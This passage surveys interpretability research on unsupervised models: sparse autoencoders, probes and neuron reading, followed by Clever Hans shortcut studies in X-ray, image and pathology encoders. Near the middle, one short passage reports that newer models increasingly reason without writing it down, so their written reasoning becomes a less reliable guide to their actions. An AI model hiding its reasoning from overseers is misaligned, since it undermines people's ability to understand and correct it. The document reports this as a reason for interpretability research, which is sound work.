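An anomaly detector does output a single meaningful number, so attribution has somewhere to start. Kauffmann and colleagues studied a simple detector, D2Neighbors, which compares a new picture x with pictures u₁, u₂ and so on of undamaged products. Its score o(x) is a "soft minimum" of the squared distances ‖x − uⱼ‖², and is high when x is far from all of them. The explanation first divides the score among the stored pictures:

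Rⱼ = o(x) · exp(−γ‖x − uⱼ‖²) / Σᵢ exp(−γ‖x − uᵢ‖²)

The constant γ controls how strongly the nearest pictures dominate. The method then divides each Rⱼ among the pixels in proportion to their squared differences from uⱼ.

A heat map of pixels shows where a picture is unusual but not what kind of pattern is responsible. Fine grain across a whole picture, for example, gives every pixel a small share of the score and is easy to overlook. Kauffmann and colleagues addressed this by adding virtual layers in front of the model. One layer applies the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a picture as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine, and the next reverses it. The model's scores stay the same, but researchers can now trace a score back to the point between the two layers and divide it among frequencies.

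If Δ is the difference between x and a stored picture, and vₖ is the k-th wave pattern, then ‖Δ‖² is the sum of (vₖ · Δ)² over all patterns. The share of pixel i at frequency k is proportional to Δᵢ vₖᵢ (vₖ · Δ). For example, if a two-pixel picture differs from the only stored picture by 3 and 1, its score is 9 + 1 = 10. The coarse pattern is (0.71, 0.71) and the fine one is (0.71, −0.71).

| | Coarse | Fine | Total |
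|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Pixel 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 2 | 10 |

The first pixel accounted for 90% of the score in the pixel totals, and the coarse pattern accounted for 80% in the frequency totals. On photographs of industrial products, the same calculation showed that part of D2Neighbors' score came from fine background detail unrelated to any defect. D2Neighbors has no learned weights and anyone can follow its arithmetic, so deep learning did not cause this flaw, but its users still needed an explanation tool to notice it.

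Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, also divided the reconstruction error of autoencoders among pixels, but their method treats the reconstruction as fixed. The resulting heat maps show where the reconstruction went wrong, but not why the network rebuilt the input that way. To judge the heat maps, the researchers compared them with defects that people had outlined by hand, and looked for accurate detectors whose heat maps missed the defect. A correct prediction for a wrong reason is called a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching people's gestures. This check needs human annotations, even though the detector was designed to work without them.

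### Explaining a single representation

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, proposed a way to apply attribution to one input's representation. They hold the representation f(x) fixed and use it to score any other input x̃:

g(x̃) = f(x) · f(x̃)

Since g outputs a single number, any standard attribution method can explain its value at the original input, x̃ = x. Photo 1 of the dogs has the representation (1, 5), so g is the first number in x̃'s representation plus five times the second. The ear contributes 1×1 + 5×1 = 6 and the grass contributes 5×4 = 20, for a total of 26, or 1² + 5². In this linear example, comparing photo 1 with itself by BiLRP and adding up each row gives the same contributions.

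The result shows which parts of an input the representation depends on most, but not what information the encoder extracts from them. For Deep Patient, the method might show that one patient's 500 numbers depend mainly on a series of lab tests, but not whether the numbers encode an illness or a doctor's suspicion of one. The method also gives more weight to large coordinates, so rescaling a representation can change its explanation.

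Crabbé and van der Schaar also explained representations by training examples. One approach estimates how much each training example affected the model's loss on a given input. A simpler one finds the training examples with the most similar representations. Joel Dudley used an informal version of this when he looked for what patients in Deep Patient's clusters had in common. Neighbors show that an encoder represents two patients similarly but not why, so a method such as BiLRP could be a sensible next step.

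### Probes

Researchers who already have a concept in mind can test for it with a linear probe, a simple classifier that they train to recognize the concept from a network's internal activity. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* illustrates this with a model of three neurons. A researcher gives the model many texts about cats and averages its activity, getting (0.8, 0, 0.35). This average defines a direction, and if a new text produces activity far along it, that suggests the text involves cats. In practice, researchers usually train the probe on examples with and without the concept. The linear classifier that Chen and colleagues used to evaluate SimCLR was also a probe.

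Probes take little compute and are often very accurate. However, a successful probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it. A probe also needs labeled examples of a concept that someone has already proposed, so it can't find features that nobody has thought of.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to find features without naming them in advance. Its input x is the activity of one layer of the original model on one token, and it works as follows:

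z = ReLU(W₁(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W₂z + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list z is much longer than x, often dozens of times as long, and each of its entries is a candidate feature. Each column of W₂ is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction x̂. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The left-hand term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the right-hand term is a penalty that pushes most of z toward zero. The popular TopK variant drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) applies this variant to a network trained on brain recordings. The motivation for sparsity is superposition. Because the overlapping features are rare, a layer's activity at any moment should be the sum of a few feature directions.

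To find and name features, researchers run a large amount of text through the original model, record its internal activations and train the sparse autoencoder on them. For each feature, they collect the passages that activate it most and ask a language model to describe what these have in common. They then give a language model the description and some further passages, ask it which ones activate the feature, and score the description by how often the answers are correct. Finally, they can turn the feature up or down while the original model is running and check whether the model's output changes in line with the description.

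Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* records that in October 2023 the company's researchers extracted a large number of interpretable features from a language model with a single layer. By 2024 they had found millions in one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o 'pensamento' da IA* (2026) recounts the best-known result, in which amplifying a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made the model mention the bridge where it was irrelevant. This is stronger evidence than a good description of the feature, because it shows that the feature affects what the model writes. Anthropic acknowledged at the time that a map of features does not explain all of a model's computations.

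The training objective may not always favor the right features. In the tiny network that stored five features as the corners of a pentagon, when features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1, their directions add up to about 0.62 times the direction of feature 2. A sparse autoencoder that had learned all five true directions could therefore reconstruct the activity perfectly with feature 2 alone. Its sparsity penalty would be about 0.62λ, compared with 2λ for the correct answer, so training would favor the wrong one. Exact coincidences like this should be much rarer in thousands of dimensions, but the objective would still favor fewer active features.

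*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, no reconstruction-based objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Chanin and colleagues described a related problem called absorption. A sparse autoencoder may have one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Activating both on "lion" would be less sparse, so the general feature may not activate on that word. A researcher who relied on the general feature's description would then be wrong about such words.

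### Three tests

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether the features are reproducible. They trained two sparse autoencoders, each with about 33,000 features, on the same layer of the small language model Pythia-160M. Both received the same eight billion tokens in the same order, and only the random starting weights differed. An algorithm then matched features between the two autoencoders to maximize the overall similarity of the pairs. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times.

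Only 42% of the features were shared, and 30% for a larger sparse autoencoder, with 131,000 features, on Llama 3 8B. Moderate changes to the similarity cutoff of 0.7 would probably not matter much, because the similarities fell into two fairly distinct groups. The share of features found in only one copy fell slowly as more copies were trained. With nine copies, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight.

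Some of the unshared features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87, against an average of 0.72. Shared features had better descriptions on average, but if a single training run misses many meaningful features, failing to find a feature is weak evidence that the model lacks it. This weakens the hope, which Paulo and Belrose trace to earlier work, of listing every feature in a model and so verifying, for example, that it will never lie.

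The instability depends partly on the method. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller sparse autoencoders with the penalty on Σ|zᵢ|, found that over 90% of features were shared. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that this older type is more stable than TopK, and that longer training increases the overlap. But larger sparse autoencoders had less overlap, so making them larger does not seem to solve the problem.

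In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested whether good descriptions of a model's features show that the model has learned anything. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced the weights with random numbers of the same average and spread. In another, they randomized everything except the token embeddings, and in a third they used the model from before training. As a control, they gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding. They trained TopK sparse autoencoders on 100 million tokens for each version and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model describe 100 features from each.

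In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The random network's features looked about as interpretable as the trained network's. A random network still turns each token into a consistent pattern of activity, so a feature that responds only to the word "often" exists before any learning and is very easy to describe.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and randomized models when they counted the distinct tokens that activate each feature. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in the randomized models they still responded to only one or a few. The scores also distinguished trained from random networks better in the smallest models, and an earlier comparison on chess games showed a clear advantage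 for training. Features from trained models may therefore still be meaningful, but a high average score is not evidence of learned concepts unless the researchers also report the score for a random network.

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders are useful for a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Linear probes on the model's raw activity were almost perfect, including on kinds of prompts absent from their training data. Classifiers limited to a few sparse features did worse, especially on the unfamiliar prompts. Astral Codex Ten reports that other attempts across the field to use sparse features, for tasks such as lie detection, also generally failed to beat simpler methods.

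The main reply is the title of a 2025 paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. Harmful intent is a known concept with labeled examples, so a probe should outperform a sparse autoencoder on it. The reply seems right, and it matters especially for unsupervised encoders, where the unknown concepts are the problem. But it makes the other two tests more important, because someone who wants to discover concepts needs to know whether a feature reflects something the model learned. A convincing description or a single training run is not enough to show this.

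### An unsupervised model of an unsupervised model

A sparse autoencoder is itself trained without labels, and its objective doesn't score what its features stand for, so it has a version of the opacity problem it is meant to solve.

The sparsity requirement rules out most of the arbitrary solutions. An ordinary autoencoder can often rotate its coordinates without raising the loss, but rotating a sparse list z would generally raise it by making many of the zero entries nonzero. Paulo and Belrose explain that training can still get stuck in many different solutions that are about equally good. They had expected those solutions to overlap more than they did. Without labels for the true features, researchers can't tell from the loss which solution is closest to the truth.

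Researchers also commonly replace the original model's activity with the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. This shows how much useful information the autoencoder has kept, but not whether the model uses those individual features, since two quite different sets of features can both preserve the information. To test that, researchers have to intervene on the original model, as with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, or collect labeled examples for the particular feature, even though unsupervised training did not need labels.

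An explanation with 131,000 entries is too long for anyone to read, so researchers use language models, which are also opaque, to describe the entries and do much of the checking.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe a pattern of internal activity in words, and another to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. The descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models they tested, and could reveal, for instance, what the model had inferred about a user's occupation. Such descriptions are far easier to use than a long list of features. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers confirmed their main findings by independent methods.

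### Reading neurons directly

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had mostly not needed to untangle networks. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had earlier helped establish the view that single neurons mix unrelated concepts. One famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects pointed shapes, which both have. He attributes most other apparent mixtures to neurons that came to respond to related things during training, such as one that first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and then to "do it yourself".

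In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately) have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he judged about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in the much older GPT-2 XL to have one main meaning. In 2023, his own project at OpenAI had interpreted only 1.7% of that model's neurons.

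The two figures come from different tools and standards, so the increase is not quite as dramatic as it looks. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *I Can See Everything* that they are not directly comparable. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, called the work interesting but not a significant update, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose. He also doubts that understanding part of what a neuron does can guarantee a complete picture, because a harmless-looking neuron might do something quite different in combination with others.

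Cammarata's result may be easier to reconcile with superposition than his essay suggests. In a language model, each neuron adds its own fixed direction to a stream of activity that all the layers share. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons in every layer, but the stream has only 1,600 numbers, so the neurons' directions overlap. The neurons themselves could still be fairly readable, and Liu and colleagues' evidence for superposition concerned such directions, not neurons.

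Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether neurons are also useful. They chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, without further training or labels. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. The neurons were about as good as trained methods at steering the model's behavior. Neurons have an advantage over sparse features as the unit of explanation because they are part of the original model and do not change when someone retrains the tool that extracts the features.

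Other new tools name patterns of activity in a language model using words from the model's vocabulary. The Jacobian lens estimates how activity in an intermediate layer affects the model's output, and uses the estimate to express that activity as words. In work they describe as preliminary, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens by grouping similar patterns of activity, discarding the groups that gave poor readings, and using LRP for the backward calculation. An image encoder such as SimCLR has no vocabulary, so its users still have to supply the names.

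Two of the leading teams have given up complete understanding as their main goal. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it can measure progress. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites a case at Anthropic where adding a direction to a model's activity worked better than more complex methods. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to decompose models fully into interpretable components. The team now prioritizes work that could help with AI safety within about 18 months.

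Lindsey's reasons are more about urgency than the failure of any one method. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. As this ability grows, a model's written reasoning becomes a less reliable guide to why it acted as it did, so researchers have to rely more on its internal activity, even though their tools explain only part of it.

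## Reliability and hidden reliance on the wrong features

A model is reliable if its outputs stay accurate under the conditions in which people use it. Engineers usually estimate reliability from held-back examples, but the estimate is too high if the model gets those examples right for a reason that doesn't hold elsewhere. This is called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse who, according to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), could not answer when he couldn't see the questioner's face.

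### How a good score can hide a bad reason

Suppose a hospital stamps text on 90% of its scans of infected patients and on 10% of its other scans. Printed text is distinctive and easy to detect, so many training objectives will make it prominent in an encoder's representations. A downstream classifier can then learn to call every stamped scan positive and the rest negative, which is right 90% of the time. If the engineers test it on a random fifth of the same hospital's scans, it also scores 90%, because the stamp is just as informative there. At a second hospital, which stamps half of its scans regardless of diagnosis, the classifier is right only half the time.

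The classifier relies on the stamp, and opacity hides this flaw. If one of the encoder's numbers were named "stamp", an engineer could see that the classifier gave it a large weight. Because the numbers have no names, the engineer sees only the 90% figure.

Models often learn such shortcuts even when the relevant features are also in the data. One reason is that the training loss scores only the answers. Another, according to *Navigating Shortcuts*, is that a shortcut can be easier to learn or less noisy than the relevant feature. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) had already described the effect in models trained with labels. Researchers paid much less attention to whether it also occurs in unsupervised models, and whether it has the same causes there.

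### Chest X-rays

Kauffmann and colleagues studied that question in a 2024 preprint, which Nature Machine Intelligence published in 2025. In one experiment they simulated a hospital early in the pandemic that had few COVID-19 scans and many older ones. They combined 2,597 chest X-rays that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had collected between 1992 and 2015, all negative because they predate COVID-19, with 535 from a public collection on GitHub, of which 342 were positive. They used PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP that other researchers had trained further on radiology images and their captions, to turn each scan into a representation, and then trained a linear classifier on the representations.

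In the preprint, the classifier reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on positives and on negatives) of 88.6%, but its performance differed greatly between the two sources.

| Test scans | Number | Classified wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-positive, GitHub | 70 | about 6 |
| COVID-negative, GitHub | 25 | 10 |
| COVID-negative, NIH | 45 | 0 |

The false positive rate was 14% over all negatives but 40% over the GitHub negatives. The GitHub scans came from many places, so they are the better guide to how the classifier would perform in a clinic.

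To find the reason, the team used BiLRP, which divides a similarity among pairs of input features. PubMedCLIP represented pairs of COVID-positive scans as similar largely because of text printed on both. Heat maps of the classifier showed that it treated markings in the upper right corner as evidence against COVID-19. Such markings were typical of the NIH scans, which made up 94% of the negatives in training. The negative scans from GitHub had different markings, and the classifier labeled many of these scans positive.

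The overall score is misleading. A classifier that ignored the lungs and called every GitHub scan positive and every NIH scan negative would get all 70 positives and 45 of the 70 negatives right, for a balanced accuracy of 82%, only about six points below PubMedCLIP's classifier.

The 40% error rate is very uncertain because it comes from only 25 scans, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 23% to 59%. Chance alone is still a poor explanation for ten errors in 25 GitHub scans and none in 45 NIH scans. A better alternative explanation is that the GitHub negatives include other kinds of pneumonia, which are probably harder to tell from COVID-19 than most of the NIH scans. A model that looked only at the lungs might therefore have made some of the same errors. The heat maps make it likely that text contributed, but they don't show how many of the errors it caused.

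### Trucks and fish

The team's experiments with ordinary photographs are more informative because they also changed the images. They tested CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which, like SimCLR, learns by matching altered crops of the same photograph. On each encoder they trained one linear classifier to distinguish eight kinds of truck and another to distinguish 16 kinds of fish, using images from ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs. For comparison they used a network of the same design trained with ImageNet's labels.

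BiLRP showed that CLIP matched two photographs of garbage trucks partly by a logo in the lower left corner. SimCLR and Barlow Twins ignored the logo and matched the trucks. But when two photographs showed people holding fish, all three encoders matched the people, with CLIP relying on faces and the other two on bodies.

The researchers then pasted a similar logo into every truck photograph, so that the logo no longer indicated a garbage truck. For fish, they separately tested the photographs that showed people, and reweighted the species so that none counted for more than ten images. The table gives accuracy in percent.

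| Encoder | Trucks | Trucks, all with logo | Fish | Fish with people | Fish without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

The truck result is convincing. CLIP had been the best of the four encoders, but it lost 4.5 points after a change that hardly affected the others. Of its 78 errors on the 400 altered photographs, 43 were trucks misclassified as garbage trucks. Fewer than 15% of the other encoders' errors were of this kind.

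The fish result is weaker than the preprint suggests. Barlow Twins lost 7.5 points on photographs with people, compared with 2.0 for the network trained with labels. But SimCLR did about equally badly with and without people, and the network trained with labels lost more on photographs without people (4.3 points) than SimCLR did (3.8). An encoder's accuracy on all the photographs is an average of its accuracy on the two groups, so it can be higher than both only if the reweighting changed the mix of species. Part of every drop in the fish columns may therefore come from giving harder species more weight.

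The pattern of errors supports the paper's interpretation better than the accuracies do. Anglers like to pose with their catch, and six of the 16 species, including coho and tench, appeared with people especially often. When SimCLR and Barlow Twins misclassified a fish in a photograph with people, they chose one of those six more than 70% of the time. The network trained with labels did so 55% of the time, so it may have had a milder form of the same bias.

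Kauffmann and colleagues repaired CLIP by finding the internal channels in an early layer that responded most to text and removing them. With five channels removed, accuracy was 85.2% on the original trucks and 85.0% on those with the added logo, so the repair eliminated nearly all of the harm from the logo without reducing accuracy on the original images. Removing 20 channels lowered both figures to 81.2%. Repairing the encoder benefits every classifier built on it, but the team tested this repair only on trucks, and it would presumably harm an application that needs to read street signs.

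### Anomaly detectors

Four years earlier, Kauffmann and colleagues had looked for the effect in three kinds of anomaly detector: kernel density estimation, an autoencoder and a deep one-class model. Kernel density estimation compares a new image with stored normal ones, much as D2Neighbors does. The autoencoder flags images it reconstructs badly. The deep one-class model passes an image through a pretrained network and measures how far the resulting features lie from those of normal images. The team tested all three on altered handwritten digits and on MVTec, a collection of photographs of industrial products in which people have outlined the defects.

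They defined a Clever Hans score as

detection accuracy − explanation accuracy

Detection accuracy is the chance that the detector ranks a defective item above a normal one. Explanation accuracy measures how well the heat map of the detector's score overlaps with the outlined defect. Both run from 0 to 100, and a large gap between them means that the detector finds defective items but its heat maps highlight areas other than the defect. The largest gap was 76 points, for the deep model on toothbrushes. It ranked defective brushes above normal ones 96% of the time, but its explanation accuracy was only about 20.

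The three detectors failed in different ways, and the 2020 study traces each failure to the detector's structure. For kernel density estimation, the argument is mathematical. The outlier score of an image x, given N stored images xⱼ, is

o(x) = −(1/γ) log Σⱼ exp(−γ‖x − xⱼ‖²)

In images with many thousands of pixels, the distances from x to the various stored images tend to be nearly equal. If they are, one can replace the exponential and the logarithm by straight-line approximations, and the formula reduces to

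o(x) ≈ ‖x − x̄‖² + constant

where x̄ is the average of the stored images. The detector therefore measures the difference from an average image that may look like no real product. The average of many planks has hardly any grain, for instance, so the grain of a perfectly good plank adds to its score. On defective planks, the grain dominated the heat maps and the small holes that were the actual defect contributed little.

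An autoencoder has a different weakness, because its reconstruction of an unusual image may not resemble any normal product. In one photograph of a bottle, it reconstructed a large contamination in the middle fairly well but harmless detail at the edge less well, so it flagged the image because of the edge. The deep model's pretrained network compresses some differences between images and stretches others. For a broken zipper, the model's score came mostly from the border between the fabric and the background, although the defect was in the opening.

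As a remedy, the researchers put the three scores on a common scale and averaged them. The combined detector ranked items slightly less well than the deep model alone but had a lower Clever Hans score. They expected it to cope better with new conditions but did not test this. The Clever Hans score also depends on the heat maps being accurate, so a poor explanation method would raise it even if the detector was sound.

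The later study, by Kauffmann and colleagues, tested how D2Neighbors performed when the photographs were shrunk differently. It used five of MVTec's 15 product types, those on which D2Neighbors had worked well. The original shrinking method kept some pixels and dropped the rest, which leaves a lot of fine grain. The new method smoothed the image first. Image quality improved, but the share of defective products that D2Neighbors missed rose from 4% to 26%, and its F-score fell from 0.92 to 0.80.

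This makes sense because D2Neighbors adds up squared differences. Suppose that grain contributes 6 to every product's score and a defect adds another 5. Normal products then score 6 and defective ones 11, so a threshold of 9 separates them. If smoothing reduces the grain's contribution to 2, the scores become 2 and 7, and every defective product passes. The defect still adds 5, but the threshold depended on the grain's original contribution. In this example, engineers could fix the problem by lowering the threshold to 5, if they noticed it and had some defective products to test on.

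The problem also affects much stronger detectors than the simple D2Neighbors. The F-score of PatchCore, which compares features from a pretrained deep network, fell from 0.92 before the change to 0.85 after it. Most of this drop came from toothbrushes, where the score fell from 0.89 to 0.64, possibly because smoothing made the thin bent bristles that count as defects less visible.

The fix was to blur every image slightly before it reached the detector, in both training and use. With the new resizing, D2Neighbors scored 0.93 and PatchCore 0.96, better than either had originally. Blurring works here because the defects in these five product types are mostly larger than the grain. I do not expect it to work for hairline cracks.

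### The learning method or the data

Kauffmann and colleagues argue in both studies that the Clever Hans effect in unsupervised learning comes mainly from the learning method, which keeps the relevant features out of the model however much data there is. In supervised learning, the effect usually comes from an accidental correlation in the data.

Their best evidence is that different methods relied on different features of the same photographs, and that the training objectives help to explain which features each method used. SimCLR and Barlow Twins are trained to match crops of the same picture. A person in the middle appears in most crops and is enough to match them, while a logo in the corner often gets cut off. CLIP is trained to match photographs with captions, and text and faces help greatly with that.

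However, comparing CLIP with SimCLR and Barlow Twins does not isolate the effect of the method, because the training data also differed. CLIP learned from captioned images from the internet, while the other two learned from ImageNet. The human-written captions are also what make logos useful.

The comparison with the supervised network is also flawed because that network learned from ImageNet's labels, which include these trucks and fish. Its training therefore directly rewarded attention to fish. A fairer baseline would be a network trained on labels for something else. VGG-16 was such a network when it matched historical tables by their borders, since it had learned from labels for everyday objects. The deep detectors in both studies also get their features from networks trained on labeled images. I think much of what Kauffmann and colleagues attribute to unsupervised learning comes from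 using an encoder for a task that its training did not target. This is normal for unsupervised encoders, but it also happens with supervised ones.

The data also matter more than the argument implies. In the X-ray experiment, every positive scan but only a few of the negatives came from GitHub, so any feature that revealed the source helped predict the diagnosis. The computer scientist Su-In Lee and her colleagues at the University of Washington had already found that systems built specifically to detect COVID-19 relied on similar shortcuts instead of genuine signs of the disease (Allen School, 2021). Earlier work on supervised models had also identified the garbage-truck logo, as the preprint acknowledges in a footnote.

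The encoder's training objective seems to largely determine which features are prominent in the representation, while the data for the downstream task seem to determine whether a classifier gains anything by using them. CLIP made text prominent, but the logo only mattered for trucks because garbage trucks had it and other trucks didn't. Engineers can therefore improve the labeled examples, which protects one downstream model, or repair the encoder, which can protect all of them.

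### Hospital signatures in pathology

Several groups have trained unsupervised encoders on scans of the stained tissue slices that pathologists examine to diagnose cancer. Hospitals cut, stain and scan tissue differently, which leaves visible traces unrelated to the patient's disease. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested how strongly ten of these encoders represent those traces.

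They chose 2,000 small image patches, covering five types of cancer from five medical centers. For each patch, they found the 50 others with the most similar representations and counted how many showed the same cancer and how many came from the same center. Their robustness index is the ratio of the two totals:

R = (neighbors with the same cancer type) / (neighbors from the same center)

If an average patch has 30 neighbors with its own type of cancer and 40 from its own center, R is 0.75. An R above 1 means similarity depends more on the disease than on the center.

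Only one encoder, Virchow2, had an index above 1, at 1.2. The lowest was Phikon-v2, at 0.74. Simple classifiers trained on the representations identified the center with 93% to 99% accuracy, compared with 69% to 83% for the type of cancer. The index is a fairly crude measure, since its value depends on how many centers and cancers are in the data. Patches from the same slide also count in both totals, which pulls the ratio toward 1. But these limitations do not easily explain why the center was easier to identify than the cancer for all ten encoders.

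An encoder can represent which hospital a patch came from without causing errors, if downstream models ignore that information. De Jong and colleagues therefore examined the mistakes of a nearest-neighbor classifier, which assigns a patch to the most common class among the patches most similar to it. When the classifier was wrong, they checked which hospital the misleading neighbors came from. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbors came from the same hospital as the misclassified patch, compared with about a fifth expected by chance with five hospitals.

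A nearest-neighbor classifier uses the whole representation, while a linear classifier could in principle learn to disregard the directions that encode the hospital. The researchers found that a linear classifier was more likely to misclassify the patches that the nearest-neighbor classifier got wrong because of the hospital. This is weaker evidence than it seems that linear classifiers rely on the hospital too, because some patches may be hard for every classifier. The researchers worry more generally that the directions for hospital and disease overlap. Hospitals treat different patients, so removing everything that reveals the hospital could also remove medically useful information.

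Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026; preprint 2025), in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, extended this work to 20 encoders, 34 medical centers and 28 biological classes, such as tissue and cancer types, and found robustness deficits in all 20 encoders. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, reports that the hospital could be identified from the representations with 88% to 98% accuracy. It also describes a model that confidently labeled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital the model had associated with healthy tissue.

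Kömen and colleagues point out that self-supervised methods are designed to capture any differences in the data, including technical ones. As with SimCLR's color shortcut, two crops from one slide share a stain and a scanner, so a model can use these features to match the crops, and nothing in the objective marks them as irrelevant. Variation in staining also affects pathology models trained with labels, but training on labels at least favors features of the disease.

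Researchers could detect the hospital signature because they suspected it and had a record of where each slide came from. In the X-ray study, BiLRP showed the printed text without anyone having to suspect it first. A heat map would probably not make stain and scanner differences obvious, however, because they are spread over the whole image.

### Larger models, more varied data and fine-tuning

In pathology, more training data does seem to help, which suggests that the learning method is not the whole problem. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), Kömen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between the amount of training data and robustness. BIFOLD reports that larger models with more diverse training data did best, together with models that learn from both images and text reports. CLIP also learned from images and text, but had trouble with logos. Training on captions steers an encoder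 toward whatever the captions tend to mention, and a pathologist's report presumably mentions the tissue far more often than the scanner.

The correlation comes from 20 existing models that also differ in size and training method, so it can't show how much of the benefit is due to data alone. There are also exceptions, such as Phikon-v2, which de Jong and colleagues found less robust than its predecessor, Phikon (0.74 against 0.84). *Atlas 2* (2026) presents a two-billion-parameter encoder trained on 5.5 million slides, and still describes a lack of robustness in the field despite ever larger and more diverse data sets.

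Adding hospitals to a dataset doesn't necessarily break the link between hospital and disease. The Cancer Genome Atlas, one of the largest public collections, has slides from more than 140 institutions. But as *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) explains, each code for a slide's source stands for one institution and one type of cancer. A model can therefore score well at identifying the cancer type by learning to recognize either the cancer or the source.

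One can also try to correct the images or representations after training. Stain normalization adjusts the colors of all slides to a common standard, and batch correction removes systematic differences between hospitals from the representations. Kömen and colleagues found that such corrections reduce the risk of errors but do not eliminate it, and *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* notes that even both together did not remove the drop in performance between hospitals.

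Changing the encoder itself has worked better so far. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) trained ten existing encoders further to make their representations depend less on stain and scanner. Every encoder improved, and the average robustness index rose from 0.72 to 0.87, where 1 would be perfect. This is the newer index from Kömen and colleagues, so the values are not comparable with the earlier ratios.

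The analysis of Phikon-v2 grouped patches from five Dutch hospitals by similarity and measured how well the groups matched known labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Before fine-tuning, agreement was 0.46 for the hospital and 0.00 for whether the patch contained cancer. Afterward it was 0.01 for the hospital and 0.67 for cancer, although none of the five hospitals had been part of the fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the three hospitals that used the same scanner had formed a single cluster, so much of the apparent difference between hospitals was probably due to their scanners.

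Filiot and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Waiv, also report a 43% gain in performance on other tasks. That figure is based on the models' rankings, and the underlying scores rose much less, for example from 54.9 to 56.6 on a set of 63 slide-level tasks. Even a small gain means that robustness did not come at the expense of accuracy in these tests.

The fine-tuning worked unevenly. The original Phikon's score rose only from 0.48 to 0.63, and it reached just 0.24 on the Dutch slides. The approach also depends on knowing which irrelevant differences to train against. Pathologists have long known that stains and scanners vary, but few people would have anticipated a logo in the corner of some garbage-truck photographs.

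## Why these models are hard to update and repair

The pathology researchers made their encoders less sensitive to the scanner by training them further. In ordinary software, an engineer would instead look for the faulty part. If a shop's program charges the wrong sales tax, they can find and correct the line that sets the rate and be fairly sure that the shipping code still works.

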